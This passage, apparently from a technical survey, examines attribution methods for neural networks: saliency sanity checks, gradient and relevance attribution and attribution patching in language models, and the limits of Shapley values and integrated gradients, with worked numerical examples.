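Guided maps can therefore show which parts of an image get through the convolutional layers, but not why the network chose one class over another.

### Why later layers stop mattering in relevance propagation

LRP with β = 0 has the same weakness for a different reason. At each layer, it multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The proof requires the matrices to converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal.

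For example, suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 30% to the other unit in that layer. If all the relevance starts in the first unit, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3 after one layer, 0.58 and 0.42 after two, and 0.505 and 0.495 after five. If it starts in the second unit, the shares are reversed. After ten layers, both shares are within 0.0001 of 0.5 in either case, so the map no longer shows where the relevance started. The later layers can affect only the overall scale, which is lost when software normalises the map for display.

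Negative entries can prevent this convergence. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 2 times its score to the unit directly below and −1 times its score to the other unit. The weights still sum to 1, but the difference between the two units' scores triples at every layer, so large positive and negative scores accumulate. This is consistent with Sixt and colleagues' finding that LRP with sufficiently large α and β did not converge but produced rather noisy maps.

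They tested the theory on 200 photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They started the backward pass from two random vectors, leaving the weights unchanged, and measured the cosine similarity of the results, where 1 means exactly the same direction. It reached at least 0.99 for all the modified methods except basic LRP and DeepLIFT. Under the converging methods, the maps for the correct class and for a random class were almost identical, with a structural similarity (SSIM) close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. LRP gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

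DeepLIFT passed the test because positive and negative scores influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT also converged. The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, which applies a ReLU to the signal itself and so is not a product of fixed matrices.

A common remedy is to use basic LRP in the fully connected layers and the other version in the convolutional layers. In VGG-16, the resulting maps did change when the weights were randomised, but mostly by becoming brighter or darker in places. The fully connected layers could not change which details the convolutional layers highlighted. According to Sixt and colleagues, this may do little harm where low-level features are enough, as in scans for Alzheimer's disease, but it matters more when an image contains both a cat and a dog.

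### Could the task explain the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of the weight test depends on the task as well as the method. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A good map for the trained network highlights the digit, and so might a good map for a random network that represents the image well, so similar maps would not be evidence against the method. Standard photographs cause a milder version of the problem, because they usually show one object in the centre.

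Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map had to differ from the obvious one. In one, the network decided whether the lower half of a digit was missing. In another, images contained a digit and sometimes a shape, and one network learned to recognise the digit and another the shape. A third joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. The guided maps of the trained networks highlighted the relevant object and differed from those of random networks, as the ordinary gradient maps did.

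These examples show that guided backpropagation can reflect learned weights, so the original results do not justify rejecting it for every purpose. But the examples do not contradict Nie and colleagues or Sixt and colleagues, whose main finding concerns the later layers. Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that could also differ in their early layers, and early filters that respond to digits but not to rectangles would be enough to change a guided map. A stricter experiment would train one network to recognise both objects and compute a separate map for each.

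### Noise, large activations and skip connections

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, accept that an explanation should depend on the weights but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. One reason is that noise improves the score. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C)/(σ²_A + σ²_B + C),

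where σ_AB is the covariance of two maps within a patch, σ²_A and σ²_B are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two identical maps with a variance of 1 get a value of 1. If each also contains independent noise with a variance of 1, the covariance stays at 1 but the variances rise to 2, and the factor drops to about 0.5. The method now appears twice as sensitive to the weights, although only its noise has changed. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, so the test favours them.

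A second reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If a pixel doesn't affect the lower layers' output, no upper layer can make it matter, so a faithful map should give it a low score before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups with the same number of units feed into a unit with random weights, and the activations in the first group are ten times as large as those in the second. If the first group contributes a positive amount, the second has about a 3% chance of contributing more.

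Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores still correlated clearly with the original ones because much of the signal bypassed the random weights, so an explanation map that changed completely would be wrong.

They also compared the weight test with a test that alters the image. For each of 1,000 photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the weight test. But guided backpropagation could do well here without explaining the choice of class. Blurring removes edges and texture, and guided maps highlight edges, so the method could be finding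 the regions where blurring destroys the most information for any classifier.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) disputes the role of large activations. Zheng, Sang and Xu started the backward pass in VGG-16 from either the largest 10% or the smallest 10% of the non-zero activations in a layer. The two maps differed when the pass started from low layers, but were practically the same when it started from high layers. The size of the activations cannot fully explain why the maps survive randomisation, though this experiment does not affect the arguments about noise and skip connections.

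Zheng and colleagues propose the same explanation for guided backpropagation and LRP with β = 0. Both rules remove negative terms, which brings each layer's result closer to that layer's activations and, layer by layer, closer to the input image. Random weights do not disturb this process if they are equally likely to point in any direction. Weights drawn from a ring worked about as well as normally distributed ones, but weights drawn from a square, which favour the diagonals, gave clearly worse reconstructions.

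In a further experiment, setting most of the upper weights to zero changed the maps much more than randomising them did. Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence against the rank-one account, which they think predicts no change. However, removing most of the weights can produce the zero and orthogonal columns that Sixt and colleagues' theorem excludes, so both explanations may be right for networks with intact connections.

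### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) introduces two new versions of the weight test. One, *Smooth MPRT*, reduces the advantage of noisy methods by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing it. It also randomises from the first layer upwards, so that intact lower layers cannot preserve the map. With averaging, gradient methods appeared less sensitive to the weights, while guided backpropagation and LRP barely changed. But the largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18, so the noise removed by averaging explains only a small part of the gap.

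*Efficient MPRT* does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into a histogram, calculates the histogram's entropy, and reports

(entropy with random weights − entropy with trained weights) / entropy with trained weights.

For example, a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives 0.25. The idea is that there is less to explain in a random network, so its map should be less orderly. Hedström and colleagues applied the test to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently the best.

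The histogram does not record where the scores are. If randomising the weights moved every high score from a dog to the sky behind it, the result would be zero, as it would for an unchanged map. Efficient MPRT avoids SSIM's bias towards noise, but it measures a different property from the one the original test was meant to check.

### What passing and failing establish

A map fails the weight test if the network's outputs change considerably but the map does not. Such a map is insensitive to the learned weights that the test replaced, at least for the images, task and similarity measure in the experiment, so it cannot explain what those weights contribute to the prediction. It may still describe other parts of the network. Zheng and colleagues, for example, used guided maps as inputs to a network that classified small photographs. The network's original decision was more likely to be correct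 when the map was enough to reproduce it.

Passing the randomisation test shows only that a method's map depends on the network's weights. If we reverse the method's pixel rankings, so that the least important pixel comes first, the rank correlation between any two of its maps stays the same, so the reversed method passes whenever the original does. The two methods disagree completely about which pixels matter, and we can't use the test to decide which is right.

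Recent papers draw different conclusions from passing the randomisation test. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) randomised a ResNet-18 from the top down and concluded from the falling correlation that its method is sensitive to the model's parameters, which is what the test measures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found low similarity after randomisation and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. This doesn't follow, because the same maps with their rankings reversed would also have passed.

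## Gradient attribution in language models

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token from the ones before it. A token cannot change slightly, as a pixel's brightness can, so an analyst using gradients on such a model has to decide what a small change in a token means and how to turn the result into a score for the token.

### From embeddings to one score per token

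The model looks up each token in a table of *embeddings*, which are vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries. Backpropagation returns one derivative per entry, and the analyst reduces these to a single number. Two common choices are the length of the gradient vector and its dot product with the embedding, which is gradient times input summed over the entries. These can give very different scores. A token with the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (1, −2) has a gradient length of about 2.2 but a dot product of 0.

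Neither number gives the effect of replacing the token, because even the sign of that effect depends on the new token. A new token with embedding (1, 2) changes the output by about (−1)·1 + 1·(−2) = −3, while one with embedding (3, 0) changes it by about +3.

Integrated gradients has a further difficulty with text, because the straight line between two embeddings passes through points that belong to no token. No word lies halfway between "good" and "terrible", and the model was never trained on such a vector. The dark images on the path from a black picture raise the same problem, but people can look at those. The choice of baseline is also awkward, because the zero vector that Sundararajan and colleagues suggested for text is usually not the embedding of any token. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) starts the path at the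 embedding of the end-of-sequence token instead. The model was trained on this token, but it marks the end of the text rather than a missing word.

Each generated token is a separate prediction with its own attribution. A 200-token answer therefore has 200 lists of scores, and every list after the first covers the tokens the model has already generated as well as the prompt.

### How normalisation and attention distort the scores

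Most current language models are *transformers*, and two of their components cause problems for gradient times input. One is the normalisation layer, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The vector (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the first output is 1. For any two-entry vector (x₁, x₂), the first output is 1 whenever x₁ is larger than x₂. Its derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are therefore zero at (3, 1), so gradient times input gives both entries a score of zero.

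Longer vectors can have non-zero gradient times input scores, but these still add up to zero. Doubling every entry leaves the normalised vector unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The slope in that direction is therefore zero, and the sum of the scores is proportional to this slope. The same property makes the zero vector a poor baseline for integrated gradients, because on the line from zero to x, the output of a normalisation layer changes only very close to zero, where evenly spaced points can miss the change. Skip connections weaken this effect in a complete transformer.

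An attention layer computes a weighted average of *value* vectors, one for each token it can attend to. The weights come from a softmax over scores that compare a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each token. Weights and values both depend on the input, so gradient times input counts their product twice. If a weight of 0.75 multiplies a value of 4, the contribution is 3, but gradient times input attributes 3 to each factor.

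*XAI for Transformers* (2022) proposes treating the attention weights and the scale in the normalisation layer as constants during the backward pass. In the normalisation example, the first output becomes (x₁ − x₂)/2, and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to the output of 1. In the attention example, the value gets the whole 3. However, a token then gets no credit for directing attention. Suppose a text gives the locations of a red key and a blue key and ends by asking for the red one. If the final "red" affects the answer only by determining which location the model attends to, it gets a score of zero.

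AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, keeps this route open. According to *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), it divides the relevance of each product between the weight and the value, then passes the weight's share back through the softmax to the queries and keys. For attention scores zᵢ and weights Aᵢ, the softmax rule is

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ·[R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ·Σⱼ R(Aⱼ)].

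*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives this rule by applying the chain rule to gradient times input. Suppose two tokens have attention scores of 1.1 and 0, attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and values of 4 and 0. The output is 3, which is split equally between the first token's value and its weight, so each gets 1.5. The softmax rule then assigns 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5), or about 0.41, to the first token's score and 0 to the second's. The remaining 1.09 of the weight's share belongs to the constant in the linear approximation of the softmax and is assigned to neither token.

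The rule's results also depend on where the zero point of the attention scores is set. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the attention weights and the output unchanged, but changes the relevances to 0.79 and −0.38. This is the same weakness that the constant-shift test showed in gradient times input, but here it occurs inside the network.

Each new type of layer needs another such rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) therefore defines rules for elementary operations, so software can handle any layer built from those operations.

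### Attribution patching

Gradients can also estimate how much an internal component contributes to a prediction. A standard test case is the prompt "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". A second prompt swaps the names, so the right answer is "John". *Activation patching* runs the model on the first prompt but replaces one component's activation with its value from the second prompt. The resulting change in the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John" measures the component's effect.

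Activation patching tests the model directly, but it needs a new run for every component. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

*Attribution patching* estimates all these effects at once. Let a be a component's activation on the first prompt, a + δ its activation on the second, and M the logit difference as a function of that activation. A Taylor expansion gives

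M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a)·δ + ½·δᵀHδ + …,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component. Both endpoints are activations that the model produces on actual text, so the method avoids the zero vector.

The approximation can fail with just two units. Suppose M is the saturating function from the section on the input gradient, 1 − ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are 1 and 0.5 on the first prompt and both 0 on the second. On the first prompt, the function is saturated, so both estimated effects are 0. But replacing a₁ with its value from the second prompt lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, while replacing a₂ leaves it at 1. If we start from the second prompt instead, both slopes are 1 and the estimated effects of 1 and 0.5 are exact, so the accuracy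 of the approximation depends on which prompt we start from.

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components, one of which is saturated attention. If there are only two tokens and one's attention score is 7 higher, its weight is 0.999 and the slope of that weight with respect to the score is about 0.0009. Replacing that token's key might reduce the gap to 0, which would lower the weight by about 0.5, but the linear estimate of the fall is only 0.006. Their improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the softmax with the new query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

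Gradient estimates can also miss a component when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. AtP\* repeats the backward pass with one layer's gradient set to zero each time and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In a ten-layer model where one layer carries the whole indirect effect, this raises the score from 0.1 to 1.2, making the component much harder to overlook. Of the three worst misses that this step corrected, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times the total effect.

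Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only to decide which components to patch first. Patching then reveals any component whose estimate was too high, but it misses important components whose estimates were too low for them to be patched. In their tests, attribution patching found the important components with less compute than the other fast methods they tried, and AtP\* improved on it.

### How closely the estimates match actual replacement

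*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from relevance propagation. Its rules hold the attention weights and the normalisation scale constant, as above, and treat smooth activation functions similarly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as a gradient taken through a replacement model with the same forward pass but a different backward pass.

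In the normalisation example, the modified rule helps when (1, 3) replaces (3, 1). The first output falls from 1 to −1, and the rule correctly predicts this change of −2, while the gradient predicts no change. But when (11, 1) replaces (3, 1), the output stays at 1, and the rule wrongly predicts a rise of 4. We would need measurements to know which kind of replacement is more typical.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 name-swapping prompts and eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects measured by activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. They highlight this example, but the gains were smaller for attention layers. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so estimates that were all ten times too large could still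 have a correlation of 1. In a separate test on subject–verb agreement, RelP selected components about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps, using a single backward pass.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors by averaging them over the five components with the largest true effects and dividing by the range of true effects. Their correction adds the second-derivative term of the Taylor expansion, which takes one more backward pass. A multi-step version divides the replacement into smaller steps and corrects each one. The table shows six of their fourteen combinations of model and task. The tasks are the name-swapping prompts, prompts where the model must continue with a larger number, and prompts that ask for a fact.

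| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, larger number | 7.4% | 0.6% | – | – |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2, larger number | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
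| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

Zhang and Wang write that one corrected step reduces the error on attention heads by 72% to 90%, but only one of the fourteen combinations in their table improves by that much, and one becomes much worse. By the completeness argument, integrating a component's gradient along the whole replacement gives its exact effect, yet for facts an error of 64% remains after ten steps. Either the output changes very abruptly along these paths, or the two calculations differ in some other way.

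Zhang and Wang trace most of the error in attribution patching to how the network responds downstream of a component, rather than to non-linearity at the component itself. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction raised it to 12th.

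A second-derivative term that is large relative to the first-order estimate can also indicate that the estimate may be inaccurate. On Pythia-410M, the recommended cut-off flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off, so the cut-off is better for deciding which estimates to recheck than which to reject.

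Zhang and Wang also contributed to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), which presents a method that needs no second derivatives. The method patches a small sample of components, takes the median error of their estimates and uses it to correct the estimates for the other components. Over many prompts for the same task, it estimates each component's recurring error.

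### Second derivatives and flat regions

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (April 2026), Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues apply second derivatives to input tokens. They argue that the second derivative can still reveal a token's influence where the gradient is zero.

This is true of x² at x = 0, where the slope is 0 and the second-derivative term gives the exact change. It is false for the paper's own example, log(1 + eᶻ) at a very negative z. At z = −10, the slope and the second derivative are both about 0.00005. Raising z to 0 raises the function by 0.69, but the slope alone predicts a rise of 0.0005, and adding the second-derivative term brings the prediction to only 0.003. Taylor's theorem guarantees the exact change only if the second derivative is taken at some unknown point between the two values, whereas HETA calculates it at the input. In the two-unit example, too, the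 second derivatives are zero where the output has levelled off. Replacing a₁ in five steps gives a better estimate, a fall of 0.4 when the true fall is 0.5.

HETA can still detect influence in a flat region because its score has other ingredients. For token i, the score is

Mᵢ·(β·Sᵢ + γ·Iᵢ).

Mᵢ measures how strongly attention connects the token to the prediction, Sᵢ is the size of the second derivatives, and Iᵢ is the change in the predicted distribution when the token is masked. The user chooses the weights β and γ. Masking is a large change and involves no derivatives, so Iᵢ can be high where all derivatives are zero. None of the three quantities can be negative, so HETA does not distinguish tokens that support a prediction from those that count against it.

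Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on 2,000 texts that each combined a passage from a story, a passage of science and a question about the science. Their measure adds up the scores of important tokens in the science passage and subtracts those in the story. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four models, compared with at most 3.78 for the best alternative and negative values for integrated gradients. Under the stated definition, the measure cannot exceed 1, because the scores in each text are scaled to add up to 1. The size of HETA's advantage has no clear meaning as a result. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking labelled the relevant words, although the table's caption refers to human annotations.

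Pramanik and colleagues also used two perturbation measures that can favour methods with higher average scores, as Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Huang and Chan's own token method, Grad-ELLM, resembles Grad-CAM. It multiplies the gradient at an attention layer's output by each token's value vector and a softened version of its attention weight, then sets negative results to zero. In their corrected tests, Grad-ELLM did well at finding words whose removal changes the output, but no method was consistently best at finding words that are enough to preserve the output.

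### Attribution through generated reasoning

When a model reasons step by step, its final answer may depend mostly on its own earlier sentences. Many methods discard the scores of the generated text and add up only the prompt's direct scores. CAGE, Walker and Ewetz's method from December 2025, traces the influence back through the generated text.

CAGE first calculates ordinary attributions for each generated token or sentence over everything before it. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the others to add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the total influence is

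A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where A contains the direct influences, A² those that pass through one intermediate step, and so on.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes a calculation and then an answer. The calculation depends 80% on the first sentence and 20% on the second. The answer depends 10% on the first sentence, 30% on the second and 60% on the calculation. Judged by direct scores alone, the second sentence is three times as important as the first. CAGE also counts each sentence's influence through the calculation, adding 0.6 × 0.8 to the first sentence's score and 0.6 × 0.2 to the second's. The totals are 58% for the first sentence and 42% for the second, which reverses their order.

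Multiplying shares assumes that the answer depended on whatever made the model write the calculation. But the first sentence might have determined only the wording of the calculation, while the answer depended only on its number. Setting negative scores to zero removes anything that counted against a step. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence and do not claim it reproduces the model's internal computation.

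The researchers tested CAGE on four models and five underlying attribution methods, scoring whole sentences to save computation. For mathematical word problems with irrelevant sentences added, they measured *coverage*, the proportion of relevant sentences whose share of the attribution is within 50% of an equal share. With four relevant sentences, a sentence counts if its share is between 12.5% and 37.5%. CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%.

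The abstract presents this 40% as a gain in faithfulness, but coverage is higher when scores are spread evenly, whether or not the model relied on the sentences equally. The largest gains came from methods that replace text, not gradients. With integrated gradients, coverage rose from 0.55 to 0.64 on the smaller Llama model and from 0.38 to 0.41 on the smaller Qwen model, but fell slightly on the two larger models. When Walker and Ewetz deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how quickly the original output became less likely, CAGE did better in every reported comparison, by an average of 11% on two datasets that required finding information and 16% on the word problems.

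### Training a model to support attribution

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published by the company Guide Labs in August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues argue that better formulas cannot solve the underlying problem. They point out that a gradient measures local sensitivity, whereas people usually want to know what would happen if a word were missing or substantially different. The gradient predicts this only if the model is close to linear over the whole change. Ordinary training does not encourage such linearity, and someone who receives a finished model may not know how linear it is.

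Madsen and colleagues support this claim with reasoning and earlier work, but the errors that Zhang and Wang measured for internal components fit it well. Those measurements also show that users can check the estimates by making some of the changes and comparing the results.

Attribution methods can replace words instead of using gradients, but if the model wasn't trained on the replacement that represents a missing word, its output may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the word is missing. Madsen and colleagues therefore require that an attribution predict the effects of a stated set of changes and that training have prepared the model for those changes.

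Their model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in tokens that training has hidden behind a special mask token, so it has learned to handle missing words. The score of token i for an output token y is

αᵢ = ℓ_y(x) − ℓ_y(x with token i masked),

where ℓ_y is the logit of y. This score measures the effect of masking directly and uses no gradient. It needs a separate run for each token, whereas one backward pass gives the gradients for all of them.

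The model also passes its final internal state through a layer of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, such as "sports" or "gradient descent". Each logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. The sum does not show how the model derived the concepts from the text, and a label may describe its concept only partly. For example, a concept labelled "sports" could also carry information about gender.

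Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. It also reports that the reduction in performance from the concept layer does not grow with scale. Both results concern capability, not the accuracy of the attributions.

Training with masks prepares the model only for inputs with masked words. In the sentence "The film was not good", masking "not" leaves a gap that the model might fill with "very" or "not", so the score from masking may not match the effect of changing the sentence to "The film was very good".

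## Why attributions that add up do not predict the effect of a change

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide the difference between an output and a reference output into one share per feature. If the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, a share of 3 means that the output would fall by 3 if that feature returned to its reference value. If two features interact, the output may change by a different amount.

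### A product and a sum with the same scores

The functions x₁·x₂ and 1.5x₁ + x₂ both equal 6 at (2, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). On the straight line between these points, the product's average slopes are 1.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Multiplying them by the distances of 2 and 3 gives integrated gradients of 3 and 3. The product's Shapley values are also 3 and 3, because whichever feature is changed from its baseline value first adds nothing and the other adds 6. Both methods also give scores of 3 and 3 for 1.5x₁ + x₂.

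| Quantity at (2, 3) | x₁·x₂ | 1.5x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Shapley values | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Fall in the output if x₁ or x₂ alone becomes 0 | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 |
| Gradient | 3 and 2 | 1.5 and 1 |

Trees have the same problem. A tree that returns 6 when x₁ and x₂ both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise, gets Shapley values of 3 and 3. So does a pair of one-split trees, one for each feature, that each add 3 when their feature exceeds 1.

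For the product, the two removal effects add up to 12, but complete scores have to add up to 6, so no complete attribution can list both effects correctly. With two features, the effect of removing one is its Shapley value plus half of the interaction. The interaction is 6 for the product and 0 for the sum, so reporting it would distinguish the two functions. But it would not predict what happens if x₁ rises to 2.5, because the Shapley calculation with this baseline never evaluates the model there.

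### What the impossibility theorem assumes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that the problem is general. Their result has four premises:

- *Completeness*, with the average output over the reference inputs as the reference output.
- *Linearity*, which the proof applies to sums of one-feature functions: each feature must get the score that its own function would get alone.
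- *A rich class of models*: a model in the class can change far from the input while staying the same near it. Neural networks easily satisfy this.
- *A local question*: the user wants to know how the output responds to changes near the input, and some of the reference inputs lie further away.

The premise about one-feature functions is necessary. Without it, a method could score x₂ by its slope and give x₁ whatever remains of the total. These scores would be complete, and the scores for a sum of two models would be the sums of their scores, yet anyone could read the slope of x₂ from its score. This method violates the premise because it gives x₁ credit even in a model that doesn't depend on x₁.

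Local questions come up often in practice. One is what a rejected applicant could change to get a better decision, which is the problem of *algorithmic recourse*. Another is whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as the background of a photograph.

### Why the scores can be no better than a guess

One feature is enough to show how the proof works. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and compare

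A(x) = x and B(x) = 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5).

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness alone gives x a score of 1 in each. But A has a slope of 1 at the input, while B rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls with a slope of −1. Increasing x from 1 to 1.1 therefore raises A to 1.1 but lowers B to 0.9.

The same construction works for any number of features if the model is a sum of one-feature functions. We can give each function whatever shape we need near the input, then raise or lower it further away until its average over the reference inputs produces the required score. For any list of scores, there are therefore two models that produce those scores but have opposite answers to the local question.

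Now suppose someone uses only the scores to decide whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. If their rule answers yes with probability p for one of these models, it does the same for the other. Its *sensitivity*, the lowest probability of a correct yes over all models in the class, is at most p. Its *specificity*, the lowest probability of a correct no, is at most 1 − p. Therefore

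sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A person who ignores the scores and says yes with probability p reaches exactly 1, and in this sense the methods do no better than random guessing.

The theorem concerns guarantees over a whole class of models, so it does not imply that the scores are random or that they mislead about most models people train. If A and B were equally likely, a rule based on the scores would be right half the time, but training may produce functions like A far more often than functions like B. How much the scores help in practice therefore has to be tested.

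Bilodeau and colleagues proved the theorems and also ran experiments on eight datasets. They conclude that users should first define the task concretely, and that simply evaluating the model repeatedly can then outperform many of the more complex attribution methods.

### Gradients and direct queries

The theorem does not cover the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, because neither is complete. The plain gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B, which correctly predicts the effect of a small change, but it can fail for large changes, as the saturation examples showed. Conditional Shapley values are complete, but they can violate the linearity premise because they share credit among correlated features. Bilodeau and colleagues cover only the marginal version and leave the conditional version as an open question.

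The most direct way to learn the effect of a change is to change the input and run the model again. For example, a bank can enter an extra $1,000 of income to see whether it would reverse a refusal. This takes one evaluation and works for both trees and networks.

Questions about many possible changes take more evaluations. Suppose the bank wants to know what share of small changes to an application would raise the predicted risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 18,400 random changes are enough to estimate this share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many features the model has. The bound that Bilodeau and colleagues prove for direct queries comes to about 20,000 evaluations. Integrated gradients usually needs far fewer evaluations, but sampling directly estimates the share the bank wants to know.

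Sampling can miss rare changes: one that appears on average once in 100,000 draws has only an 18% chance of appearing in 20,000. Finding the best change for an applicant is also harder than testing a proposed one. Attributions may help choose where to start the search, but the theorem rules out any general guarantee that the choice will be good.

### Equal shares and misleading signs

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) had already used specific models to raise similar objections in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. If a model multiplies d independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same Shapley value, f(x)/d. With two features at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 10, for example, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. But raising x₁ by 1 increases the output to 11, while raising x₂ by 1 increases it only to 1.1.

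Even the sign of an attribution can mislead someone deciding how to change a feature. Suppose a person's rating is 2 − (x − 1)², where x is the only feature and has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average rating is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets a rating of 2, so x has a Shapley value of 2. Any change to x would lower this person's rating, since 2 is the maximum, but they might try to raise x further because its Shapley value is positive and x is already above average.

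Conditional Shapley values depend on which columns count as features. In the AND function, each of the two features gets 0.375 for the input (1, 1). Adding an exact copy of x₂ to the table raises the score of x₁ to 0.417, while x₂ and its copy get 0.167 each. Their total of 0.333 is less than x₂ got alone. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore disagree if one left out a column that duplicates a sensitive feature.

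They also question the argument that the Shapley value is the only formula with the right properties. That uniqueness depends on the rule for sums of games. Without it, a method could divide the total equally among all features that have any effect. In the earlier credit score, income and time at the address would then each get −5, instead of 20 and −30. Nobody would accept this as an explanation of a linear model, yet the Shapley value also divides the total equally for products of zero-centred features.

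### An irrelevant feature with the largest score

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing them at their current values keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed.

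*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), also by Huang and Marques-Silva, includes a function of four binary features. The function returns 1 if x₄ is 1 and exactly two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, and 0 otherwise. It therefore returns 1 for (1, 1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1), and 0 for the other 13 inputs.

At (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 0. Fixing x₁, x₂ and x₃ at 1 guarantees this output, because all three are then 1 instead of two. This is the only minimal set that guarantees it, since changing any one of these three features to 0 changes the output to 1. So x₁, x₂ and x₃ are relevant and x₄ is irrelevant.

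The table shows the expected output when all 16 inputs are equally likely. The rows give how many of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are already known to be 1.

| Known among x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₄ unknown | x₄ known | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Two | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

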